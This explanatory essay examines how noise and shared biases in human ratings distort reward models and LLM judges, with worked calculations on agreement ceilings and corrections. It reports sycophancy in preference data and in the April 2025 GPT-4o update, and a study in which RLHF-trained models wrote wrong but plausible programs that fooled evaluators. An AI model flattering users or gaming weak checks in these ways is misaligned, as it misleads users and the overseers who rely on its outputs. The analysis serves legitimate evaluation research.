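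Raters who use AI tools may pick up a shared bias from the tool. If several raters ask the same chatbot which response is better and submit its answer, their votes are no longer independent, and a majority can be several copies of the same answer. This would also make an LLM judge based on that chatbot look more accurate than it is. Suppose the judge is right 75% of the time and unaided raters are right 80% of the time, with independent errors. The judge and raters then agree on 65% of comparisons. If 30% of the labels are instead copied from the judge's answers, agreement rises to about 76%, although the judge has not improved. Developers can't easily find out how often raters do this, because raters have a reason to hide it.

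### Agreement with the user

A sycophantic AI system tells users what they want to hear. Human ratings could encourage this if raters prefer responses that agree with them. The risk is greatest when the rater is also the user, as in Anthropic's dataset, where crowd workers held the conversations and then chose between the replies.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) provided early evidence of a shared bias. Sharma, Tong and colleagues used a language model to describe the responses in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset, then tested which features predicted the raters' choices. Whether a response matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful responses, but the preference for agreement becomes a problem when a truthful response has to disagree with the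 user.

The correlation between agreement and preference overstates raters' bias toward agreement, because users are often right and a response that agrees with a correct statement deserves to win. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) accounts for this with a grader that factors in whether the user's claim is valid. The paper applies the grader to Anthropic's data, Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment.

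They found that preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. They conclude that preference data encourages agreement in some cases, depending on the subject, how open the user is to correction and how the ratings were collected, but does not encourage flattery in general. They also cite work on four datasets in which socially sycophantic responses won slightly more often than they lost.

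On this evidence, the bias looks smaller and less consistent than it did in 2023. Even if the average bias is small, most raters may still prefer the wrong answer in some kinds of conversation, such as those where someone asks for support in a quarrel and is partly to blame. The average also covers only the responses that people rated. Training produces new responses and selects them for whatever the reward model has learned to score highly.

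### Random errors in training

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the effect of wrong labels by adding them deliberately. They had a small language model write pairs of summaries or conversational replies, and a larger reward model labelled the better one in each pair. They treated these labels as correct, so they could corrupt any share of them. They then trained the small model on the comparisons and measured its win rate, which is how often the reward model rated its new outputs above those of the starting version.

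The experiment is best known for showing that 10 percentage points more noise can lower the win rate by 30 points, but losses of 20 to 30 points occurred only when more than 40% of the labels were already wrong. Below 30% noise, the same increase lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. With 45% wrong, training still produced a model that beat the starting version more often than not. With 50% wrong, the labels contained no information and training made the model slightly worse.

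A formula that Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, use for wrong labels helps to explain this shape. Let p be the probability that a rater's true preference is for A, and suppose that a share ε of labels then flips at random. The probability that the record shows A as the winner is

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p),

which differs from one half by (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). Flips therefore shrink every preference by the factor 1 − 2ε but don't reverse any of them until ε passes one half. The factor is 0.8 when 10% of labels flip, 0.4 at 30% and 0.1 at 45%.

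A developer can make up for the weaker signal by collecting more comparisons. At a noise rate of ε, estimating a close preference as precisely as with clean labels takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many. That is 1.6 times as many at 10% noise, 6 times at 30% and 100 times at 45%, so the number needed rises faster as noise increases.

Later papers tend to repeat the 30-point figure without its range, as Xu and colleagues do. *Robust Preference Optimization* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also omits the range, and combines the figure with another estimate from Gao and colleagues, that 20% to 40% of preference pairs are noisy. Together, the two figures suggest that a little more noise in typical datasets would sharply reduce performance. But the noise estimate includes rates at which crowd workers disagree with experts, and disagreement overstates error when both sides make mistakes. In the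 earlier calculation for MultiPref, raters disagreed on 27% of comparisons although each erred on only 16%. At a noise rate of 16%, a few more mistakes would reduce performance only slightly.

Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of label noise. In the first, labels flipped at a fixed rate. In the second, they flipped more often when two responses were close in quality. In the third, labels came from reward scores with random errors added. All three did similar harm at the same noise rate, and the researchers suggest that the rate matters more than the type.

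That conclusion doesn't extend to shared bias. In all three versions, the better response is still more likely to win each comparison, so enough data would always reveal it. The reward model that supplied the "true" labels had also learned from human choices. If those raters favoured confident or agreeable answers, the experiment counted their preference as correct.

Xu and colleagues come closer to modelling shared bias by letting ε vary between comparisons. Where ε exceeds one half, 1 − 2ε is negative and the recorded votes favour the worse response, so more data makes a reward model more confident in the wrong ranking. But their model predicts flips partly from the size of the difference in length, regardless of which response is longer. It can therefore represent raters who make more mistakes when the lengths are very different, but not raters who prefer the longer response.

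### What training does with a shared bias

Suppose confidence sways raters somewhat, and a reward model trained on their choices scores each answer as its quality plus half its assertiveness. Suppose also that quality and assertiveness are independent and normally distributed among the answers a model can produce, each with a standard deviation of 1. An answer whose reward is one standard deviation above average will then, on average, be 0.89 above average in quality and 0.45 above average in assertiveness. Training towards such answers makes the model more assertive, but it raises quality about twice as much.

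If the task is so hard that the model's answers hardly differ in quality, the standard deviation of quality might fall to 0.2. An answer one standard deviation above average in reward would then be only 0.07 better in quality but 0.93 more assertive. The raters are no more biased than before, but the model can now raise its reward mainly by being more assertive.

Hosking and colleagues found early hints of this in real systems. At the same rated quality, Llama 2, which Meta had trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than the other models they tested. They call this result preliminary because the models also differed in many other ways.

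The best-known experiment is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model answered a two-option question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. People judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

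For the questions, the team used two reward models, one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgments of arguments about such stories.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
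| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong on 58.5% of two-option questions, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task, made more errors on the trained model's outputs, which is what a shared bias would produce.

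The programming task had no reward model. Instead, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark, because evaluators in a pilot study had usually tested a program on two or three simple inputs. This was a very good proxy by the usual standard, since its correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one human and another. The programs' actual correctness predicted human verdicts less well, with a correlation of 0.49.

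The proxy matched the evaluators so well because both checked only easy cases, and training led the model to write wrong programs that passed those checks. Its wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full tests, while the untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators spent slightly longer on them, an average of 558 seconds instead of 540, and still made more mistakes.

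### A dispute about the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-examined the original code and found serious problems with the question-answering task. During training, the program cut each story off after a few hundred tokens (pieces of words). They estimate that in 86% to 88% of cases the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the story, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right. When the critics ran the original code, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

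This is an extreme version of the hard task described above. The model couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify it, so training could only improve persuasiveness. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with full stories, a newer model and room for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the stories cut as before, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They re-ran only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the human evaluation.

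In a reply printed with the critics' forum post, Wen and colleagues say that many developers cut long texts to save computing power. They say they withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. The second point is partly persuasive, since human raters often judge answers without reading the sources. But the evaluators in this study were given the story, and a model that can't see the relevant passage is a poor substitute for one that could have answered correctly but learned to mislead instead.

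The programming result is stronger. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense programs, but the critics write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. Wen and colleagues report that a model trained on true correctness became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. However, only ten students judged the programs, and the increase in their error rates is barely significant (p = 0.049).

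The question-answering figures show what happens when a model has little chance of being right and the grader can't tell whether it is, so they shouldn't be used to estimate the effects of ordinary training. The programming figures are more worrying, because the reward on those tasks was correlated with correctness and the model could have improved by writing better programs.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

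A shared bias can also get past the checks on a commercial product. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It writes that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". The company's automatic evaluations of the new version generally looked good. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's.

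Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because of the users' ratings. It now calls this the wrong decision. A larger A/B test would not have helped, because it would have measured more precisely how much users liked the flattering version.

The hands-on testers complained about tone and style, but none of them flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for it. The case shows that a vague objection from a few experienced people can be worth investigating even when it conflicts with a large sample, but it doesn't show that experts would reliably catch such a bias.

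It is also weaker evidence about thumbs-up ratings than it may seem. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures for how much each change contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information. Chandna and colleagues also point out that ratings from users in the middle of their own conversations differ from the judgments of paid annotators. A user who has just described a quarrel with a friend has a personal reason to like a reply that takes their side, while an annotator reading the same exchange does not.

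In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It has since added tests for sycophancy and says it will hold back a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. Asking for ratings later should help with flattery that users come to regret, but it will help less when users follow bad advice and never find out that it was bad.

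## What rater noise does to a proxy's measured accuracy

When raters disagree about an item, no proxy can match all of them, so a dataset with noisy labels has a ceiling on how often any proxy can agree with the human labels. For two-way choices, the rate at which two people agree is the lowest value this ceiling can have, though researchers sometimes treat it as the ceiling itself. A proxy that agrees with raters as often as they agree with each other may therefore be as good as possible, or it may still make many avoidable mistakes.

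### Deriving the ceiling

Suppose raters choose between A and B without ties, and a share t of the pool prefers A on a particular item. Two raters drawn at random agree with probability

t² + (1 − t)².

A proxy that always gives the same verdict does best by siding with the larger group. It then matches a randomly drawn rater with probability

max(t, 1 − t).

If the pool of raters splits 84 to 16, two raters agree 73% of the time, but the best proxy matches a rater 84% of the time. The proxy does better because it always picks the majority's choice, while each rater has a 16% chance of being in the minority. The two probabilities are equal only when the raters are unanimous (both 100%) or evenly split (both 50%).

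Now let a be the average agreement between two raters across a whole dataset. The ceiling lies between

a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

It equals a if every item is either unanimous or evenly split. It reaches the upper limit if every item splits in the same proportion. (Solving the first formula for the larger share gives a concave curve, so variation between items can only lower the average.)

At 73% agreement, the ceiling could be anywhere from 73% to 84%. The two extreme cases look like this:

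| | 46% of items unanimous, 54% evenly split | Every item splits 84 to 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 73% | 73% |
| Three raters all agree | 60% | 60% |
| Four raters all agree | 53% | 50% |
| Four raters split 2–2 | 20% | 11% |
| Best proxy matches one rater | 73% | 84% |
| Best proxy matches the majority of three | 73% | 93% |

Suppose a proxy matches single raters 73% of the time. If raters split evenly on some items and the proxy picks the majority's choice on all the others, nothing could improve its score. But the proxy would also score 73% if one response were always better and the proxy and each rater independently picked it 84% of the time. It would then be about as good as one rater and wrong on 16% of items.

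The last row matters because many test sets use majority labels, and the ceiling can depend on how many votes decide each label as well as on the raters.

All of this assumes that the proxy has no information about which rater it will be compared with. A proxy personalised to that rater's tastes could exceed the ceiling.

### Why three votes per item are not enough

A developer with three votes on every item cannot find out which case applies by counting unanimous items, however many items there are. Three raters all agree with probability 1 − 3t(1 − t), and two raters agree with probability 1 − 2t(1 − t). Averaged over items, both depend only on the average of t(1 − t), so the third vote adds nothing about how the splits vary from item to item. For example, if two raters agree 73% of the time, three will be unanimous about 60% of the time, whatever the mixture of items.

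With four votes, a 2–2 split becomes possible, with probability 6t²(1 − t)². Because this depends on the square of t(1 − t), its average across items is larger when some items are evenly split and others are unanimous than when all items are alike. In the table, the average is 20% in the first case and 11% in the second, and a few hundred items would be enough to tell these apart.

Four votes per comparison narrow the range of possible ceilings considerably, but they don't determine the ceiling exactly, because different mixtures can produce the same vote counts. MultiPref has four votes on every comparison, although its ties and two rater pools complicate the calculation.

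A developer who has only three votes per item can use a separate judge in place of a fourth vote. The researchers can serve as that judge in the data from Stiennon and colleagues, where a single labeler agreed with them 72% of the time and a majority of three labelers agreed 77% of the time. If every labeler and researcher made independent errors at the same rate, the 72% agreement would mean that each was right 83% of the time. A majority of three would then be right 92% of the time and agree with a researcher 78% of the time. If every pair of summaries were instead either a clear win for one summary or a toss-up, using a majority would have left agreement at 72%.

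The observed 77% is much closer to the first prediction. If researchers and labelers had the same preferences, the gain from using a majority on an item would be

t(1 − t) − 4t²(1 − t)²,

so an average gain of 5 points provides the same information as the count of 2–2 splits. It would put the ceiling for single labels between about 80% and 83%, near the top of the 72% to 83% that the agreement rate alone allows.

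This result is less certain than the arithmetic suggests, because the researchers were a separate pool. If they had firmer views than the labelers about which summary was better, a majority of labelers would gain more than the formula predicts. The paper also gives standard errors of 2 to 4 points for similar agreement rates, so the data can't distinguish 77% from 78%, and even the difference between 72% and 77% is not far outside the margin of error. Still, the result is better evidence about the ceiling than the agreement rate is, and it suggests that a good proxy could match these labelers more often than they matched each other.

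### Published comparisons with human agreement

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make the most explicit claim that human agreement limits a proxy, in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. They trained a model to write grading criteria for a research question, and an LLM judge used those criteria to score two AI-written reports on that question. For the human labels, 16 experts with at least a master's degree compared 5,651 pairs of reports, with three experts judging each pair. The experts agreed with each other 71.4% of the time.

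The best version of the system matched the human label on 65.7% of test pairs, while GPT-5 matched it on 60.3% when scoring reports without specific criteria. Lv and colleagues call the 71.4% a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on these labels. They conclude that their system has closed most of the gap, and that its remaining errors come largely from ambiguous pairs rather than a lack of ability.

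With 71.4% agreement, the ceiling for matching one expert is between 71% and 83%. But the test labels were majority votes of three experts, which puts the ceiling between 71% and 92%. The system has made about 73% of the possible improvement over guessing (50%) if the ceiling is 71%, but only 37% if it is 92%. The claim about ambiguous pairs is therefore plausible only if the dataset resembles the left-hand column of the table.

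The paper also reports that all three experts agreed on 57.8% of pairs. This adds little, since 71.4% agreement between two raters already implies that about 57% of pairs will be unanimous. The system's accuracy on the unanimous pairs alone would be more informative. A proxy that always picked the option most experts would prefer would score 99% on those pairs if experts split in the same proportion on every pair, and about 87% if they either all agreed or split evenly on each pair. A score near 70% would show that the system makes many mistakes that disagreement between experts can't explain.

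The true mixture is probably between the extremes. Kappa was 0.50 for questions on law and regulation and 0.35 for questions on the arts, so disagreement varied by topic. Lv and colleagues also filtered the reports so that experts compared only the two best candidates for each question. This makes the pairs harder for both people and proxies to judge, so a proxy that scores 65.7% here could be better than one that scores higher on an easier dataset.

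Stiennon and colleagues found that their larger reward model agreed with labelers on summaries of news articles 66.5% of the time, while labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. The model therefore predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler did, which was a good result given that it had learned from summaries of Reddit posts. However, the highest achievable agreement with labelers could have been as high as 79%.

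In *TaP*, by contrast, language models agreed with human raters more often than the raters agreed with each other. Three PhD students labelled 300 pairs of Chinese responses and agreed with each other 78% of the time on average. Six language models labelled the same pairs, and each model's average agreement with the students was 1 to 6 percentage points higher. *TaP* takes this high agreement as a sign that the models' labels reliably reflect human preferences.

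A proxy can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other without being superhuman. When raters agree 78% of the time, the ceiling on a proxy's measured accuracy is between 78% and 88%, so any fairly accurate and consistent proxy could exceed their agreement rate. If we ignore ties and assume everyone's errors are independent, the students were right about 88% of the time and the models between 89% and 95%.

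The agreement between the models makes the assumption of independent errors doubtful. On this calculation, DeepSeek V2.5 and Llama 3.1 would each be right about 95% of the time, so if their errors were independent they would agree on 90% or 91% of pairs. They actually agreed on 96%. Their labels probably shared some errors or reflected some of the same preferences, so high agreement among the models is weak evidence that they were right. The students also differed, with one matching DeepSeek's labels 90% of the time and another only 80%, so it is unclear whose preferences the models' labels reflected.

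### An automated grader for expert work

A fast proxy is especially useful when a careful human judgment takes hours. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) introduced an OpenAI benchmark of realistic work from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet, legal document or slide deck. Experts in the relevant occupation compared a model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and an expert's first review of a task took 109 minutes.

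Patwardhan and colleagues collected three outputs from each model for each of the 220 tasks in the public set, and had three experts grade each output. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or roughly 2,000 hours of expert time even at an hour each. To make grading cheaper, they built an automated grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

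These are not ordinary agreement rates, because verdicts could include ties. The paper gives each verdict a score of 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the professional's is better and 0.5 for a tie. If H is the expert's score and A is the grader's, their agreement on that comparison is

1 − |H − A|.

Two verdicts score 1 if they match, 0 if they pick opposite winners, and one half if only one of them is a tie. A grader could therefore score at least 50% without looking at the work, by calling every comparison a tie.

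A rough conversion to accuracy treats the figures as two-way agreement rates and assumes that all experts make independent errors equally often. If m is the probability that an expert is right, the formula for two raters gives m = 82%. If g is the probability that the grader is right, it agrees with an expert with probability

gm + (1 − g)(1 − m),

which gives g = 74%. A gap of 5 points in agreement thus becomes a gap of 8 points in accuracy, and the grader makes about 45% more errors than an expert. Random errors by raters make proxies look more alike than they are, because every difference in accuracy shrinks by the factor 2m − 1, here about 0.65.

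The conversion depends on how disagreement is distributed across comparisons. If every comparison were either clear to all experts or a toss-up with no right answer, 42% would be clear. The experts would always be right on those, and the grader would have to be right on 88% of them to reach its overall score.

Experts' error rates also seem to vary by model. If experts were wrong 18% of the time for every model, a model whose work was always worse would still win about 18% of its comparisons. GPT-4o, the weakest model for which the paper gives a figure, won only 12.5%. Ties may account for some of the difference, but experts probably also make fewer errors on the worst outputs because those are easier to judge.

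Experts agreed most with each other and with the grader on the less capable models, whose work was easier to distinguish from a professional's and was rarely preferred. For GPT-4o, a program that always picked the professional's work would agree with experts up to 87.5% of the time. An average over strong and weak models can therefore overstate how well a grader judges close comparisons, which is where developers most need it.

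Patwardhan and colleagues found that the grader agreed less with experts on work from capable OpenAI models. They point to evidence that language models often favour their own responses. Such a bias could affect a comparison between companies much more than the overall 5-point gap suggests, because it would repeatedly favour the same company.

The agreement figures also exclude 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader often couldn't grade or was unlikely to grade reliably. Some required internet access, and three needed programming languages other than Python. The paper still recommends expert comparison and does not present the grader as a full substitute for it, which seems right given these limits.

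### Correcting a correlation

When raters give scores instead of choosing a winner, developers usually report a correlation between the proxy's scores and the human ones. Noise lowers correlations as well. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of X × reliability of Y).

Reliability is the share of a measurement's variation that would recur if someone measured again with fresh random errors. The correlation between two raters who score the same items is a common estimate of the reliability of human ratings. A developer who wants to know how well a proxy's actual output tracks human opinion should correct only for noise in the human ratings, because any noise in the proxy is part of its performance.

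Suppose a proxy has a correlation of 0.55 with single ratings, and the correlation between two raters is 0.49. The correlation corrected for rater noise is 0.55 / √0.49 = 0.79. This estimates the correlation the proxy would have with the average rating from a very large number of raters.

The number of ratings per item therefore has a large effect on the reported figure. If ρ is the correlation between two raters, the average of n ratings has reliability

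nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With three raters per item, reliability rises from 0.49 to 0.74, and the same proxy's observed correlation rises from 0.55 to about 0.68. With ten raters, the correlation would be 0.75. A paper that averaged ten ratings per item could report a much higher correlation than one that used single ratings, even if both tested the same proxy on the same items.

The conversion for GDPval is a special case of Spearman's correction. When two labels are equally common, the correlation between raters is twice their agreement rate minus one. The grader's correlation with an expert would then be 0.31, and the correlation between experts would be 0.42. Dividing 0.31 by √0.42 gives about 0.49, which corresponds to 74% accuracy.

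Spearman's correction assumes that raters' errors are independent of each other and of the proxy's errors. A bias that raters share violates this assumption and makes their scores more alike, which the correction treats as reliability. The corrected correlation then estimates how well the proxy tracks the rater pool's average judgment, including the shared bias.

In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reward for passing two easy tests correlated more strongly with human verdicts (0.59) than the programs' true correctness did (0.49). Correcting for disagreement between evaluators, whose verdicts correlated at 0.63, raises these figures to 0.74 and 0.62. The flawed reward still has the higher correlation because the correction divides both figures by the same number.

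### When a worse proxy scores higher

Random rater errors lower the scores of good and bad proxies but tend to preserve their order. If the errors come from a shared bias, however, the proxy that makes more mistakes can score higher.

In an invented dataset, the longer answer is better on 80% of items, and every rater picks it. On the other 20%, the longer answer is worse, but 60% of raters prefer it, as crowd workers sometimes did when long answers contained errors. One proxy picks the answer with more words, and another always picks the better answer.

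| Measure | Always picks the longer answer | Always picks the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 100% |
| Agreement with one rater | 92% | 88% |
| Agreement with the majority of three | 93% | 87% |
| Agreement with the majority of a very large pool | 100% | 80% |

Both proxies match the raters on the 80% of items where everyone agrees. On the other 20%, the word counter matches 60% of raters and the correct proxy matches 40%, so their measured accuracies are 92% and 88%. The word counter's lead grows as more votes go into each label.

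Two raters in this example agree 90.4% of the time. A developer who used that rate as the pass mark would accept the word counter and reject the proxy that is never wrong. The word counter reaches the ceiling of 92%, which is the highest possible agreement with the raters, so a proxy can reach it by copying their mistakes.

A larger test set wouldn't help either. On 1,000 items with one label each, a 4-point lead would be nearly three standard errors, and the developer would probably call the word counter's advantage statistically significant.

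When two proxies are compared on the same labels, only the items on which they differ affect the result. If they differ on a share D of items, and a share p of raters sides with the first proxy on those items, its lead in agreement is

D(2p − 1).

In the example this is 0.2 × (1.2 − 1) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. Apart from sampling error, the better proxy will score higher as long as raters agree with it on more than half of the items where the two proxies differ. A developer can therefore learn a lot by having someone with more time or expertise check just those items. In the example, that would mean checking 200 of the 1,000 items, and the check would show that the word counter was wrong on all 200.

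An overall score can hide a bias in the proxy even when raters share no bias. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits, then tested how often their reward models and other people preferred the edited versions. People preferred them 84.1% of the time and the larger reward model 82.8%. But when the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred it 76.4% of the time and the reward model only 62.6%. The researchers could find this 14-point gap because they knew each edit was meant to improve the summary.

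### Separating items by disagreement

In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) propose reporting a proxy's performance separately for items on which raters agree and items on which they disagree. Their largest datasets have five human labels per item and concern natural language inference, in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. As the LLM judge, they used Claude 3 Sonnet and took its most common answer over 20 runs.

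On one set of items from MNLI, the judge looked as good as a person. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 between the judge and the majority label, and 0.70 among the human raters. Dividing the items by the number of raters who chose the majority label gave a different picture:

| Raters who agreed | Share of items | Alpha among raters | Alpha between judge and majority | Judge matches majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
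| All five | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four of five | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Fewer | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

The LLM judge seems to do better than people on items where raters disagree and much worse than people on items where raters agree. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy labels make LLM judges falsely appear to approximate the human majority.

Part of this contrast comes from the method. Alpha is 1.00 among raters on the unanimous items because the researchers selected those items for unanimity. A new human rater would disagree with some of the labels too. Similarly, selecting the contested items for disagreement guarantees a low alpha among the raters. The judge also has an easier task on these items, because it is compared with a majority label while the raters are compared with each other.

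Holding out one of the five raters gives a fairer comparison. The other four agree on the 58% of items where the vote was unanimous, and on another 5% where the held-out rater was the only dissenter (a fifth of the 25% that split four to one). When the other four agree, the held-out rater therefore matches them 92% of the time (58/63). By the same calculation, the judge matches them about 88% of the time, so it trails by 4 points instead of the 11 between 89% and 100%.

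On SNLI, a similar dataset, the held-out rater matches the other four 91% of the time and the judge only 80%. The overall alphas of 0.68 for people and 0.63 for the judge had suggested a much smaller problem. Stratifying therefore does reveal errors that human disagreement can't excuse, even after this adjustment. (Elangovan and colleagues did not tune their prompts for each model, so the figures aren't a fair estimate of the best the judge could do.)

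Their results for preferences between chatbot answers are too sparse to add much. For each of the three chatbot pairs they report from MT-Bench, only 11 to 26 comparisons had unanimous votes. The GPT-4 judge agreed with those votes between 57% and 91% of the time, depending on the pair, but with so few comparisons, a handful of verdicts could account for much of that range.

Elangovan and colleagues also simulated a judge that chooses labels at random. When two human raters disagree on a two-way choice, a random label always matches one of them. On a set of items with enough disagreement, the random judge therefore appears to agree with people more than people agree with each other. This can mislead comparisons restricted to contested items. It shouldn't happen across a whole dataset of two-way choices, except by chance, because two raters from the same pool agree at least half the time on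 average.

The paper's distinction between random and systematic error also matters to developers who hope to improve a judge by asking it repeatedly. On MNLI, the judge's answers had an alpha of about 0.96 across runs, even though the researchers had set it to vary its answers. A majority vote over 20 runs would therefore repeat most of its mistakes.

Stratification works best when disagreement comes from slips or difficult items, because unanimous labels are then nearly always right. It is less useful against a bias that raters share. On the items in the invented dataset where 60% of raters prefer the longer, worse answer, five raters will all choose the wrong answer 7.8% of the time and all choose the right one 1% of the time. Keeping only unanimous votes would discard most of these items, but almost eight in nine of the rest would have the wrong label. The word counter would still score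 higher than the correct proxy, although its lead would shrink from 4 points to less than 2.

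## Correcting for rater error when a right answer exists

When an item has a right answer, researchers can estimate how often raters get it wrong and correct their results for it. One way to estimate this is to mix in items whose answers are already known. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, did this in a March 2026 study of whether a popular coding benchmark overstates how useful AI-written code is.

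### Patches that people had already accepted

The SWE-bench Verified benchmark gives an AI system a real problem reported in an open-source software project. The system writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), and a program runs tests on it. These tests are a proxy for the judgment of the project's maintainers, who decide which patches to merge.

METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches by five AI models, most of which had passed the tests. It mixed in 47 human-written patches for the same kinds of problem, all of which the projects had once merged. METR did not tell the maintainers which patches were which, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written ones.

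METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model whose patches were accepted as often as the merged human ones would score 100%. The maintainers' adjusted acceptance rate is about 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the automated tests, compared with about 35 points before the adjustment. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be different for current systems.

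### Testing the adjustment

Let s be the rate at which maintainers accept good patches and f the rate at which they accept bad ones. If a share g of the patches is good, the maintainers will accept

observed rate = s × g + f × (1 − g),

and solving for g gives

g = (observed rate − f) / (s − f).

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls it the Rogan–Gladen estimator and applies it to LLM judges, with human labels as the truth. In METR's study, the human reviewers are the imperfect test and the projects' past decisions are the truth.

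METR's adjustment divides by 0.68, which assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch (f = 0). If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted figure is 34 / 68 = 50%. But if they accept 10% of bad patches, the adjusted figure is (34 − 10) / (68 − 10) = 41%.

The effect on METR's result is smaller than this example suggests, because METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected without relying on a review. Maintainers could wrongly accept only patches that had passed. The two reported gaps imply that on average about 58% of patches passed the tests and maintainers accepted about 23% of all patches. If f is 10% among the patches that passed, the adjusted gap grows from 24 points to about 28, so ignoring f makes the models look somewhat better than they are.

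METR has a little evidence about f. Maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and accepted a patch for only one of those problems. METR counts this as an error in the tests. Even if the maintainer was wrong, f would be only about 4%. But bad patches that pass the tests are probably harder to spot than ones that fail, so f could be higher for patches that pass.

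The estimate of s is also uncertain, because it comes from only 47 patches. A standard 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%. A model with an observed rate of 34% would have an adjusted rate of 62% at the bottom of that range and 42% at the top. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Across the range, the average gap between tests and maintainers would be anywhere from 16 to 30 points. It would disappear only if maintainers accepted about 39% of good patches, which is far outside the interval. (The true uncertainty is larger than 47 separate patches would suggest, because one unusually strict reviewer out of four could lower the whole figure.)

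### Why maintainers rejected merged code

The formula treats all 47 human patches as good and every rejection of one as an error. Some of the rejections behind the 32% figure may have other explanations, which affect the correction differently.

The reviewers lacked their usual automated checks because METR had uploaded the patches to copies of the projects as they stood when each problem was reported. Without those checks, a maintainer might be more cautious. If this affects good patches from people and from AI models equally, dividing by s is the right way to remove the effect.

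Standards may also have changed since the projects merged the human patches. If METR wants to know whether a project would have merged the AI patch at the time, stricter modern standards distort the results for both kinds of patch, and the division corrects for this. If METR wants to know whether a maintainer would merge the patch today, some of the human patches are no longer good enough, and maintainers were right to reject them. Suppose this is true of 7 of the 15 rejected patches. Maintainers then accepted 32 of the 40 that are still good, or 80%, and dividing by that rate corrects an observed 34% to 43% instead of 50%.

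If reviewers recognised code that was already in their own project, the error could go in the other direction. They would accept good human patches more readily than equally good AI patches, so 68% would be too high a baseline for the AI models and the real gap would be smaller.

Many of the rejected patches seem to have been nearly mergeable. Maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and they put about 85% of the human patches at least 80% of the way there. METR got very similar results when it repeated its analysis with this looser standard, so the gap is unlikely to come only from reviewers being strict about minor details.

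The study gives strong evidence that the tests were too lenient, but much weaker evidence about how lenient. The correction also works only for averages. It estimates how many good patches the maintainers rejected, but not which ones, so it can't correct the individual labels a developer would need to train a reward model.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

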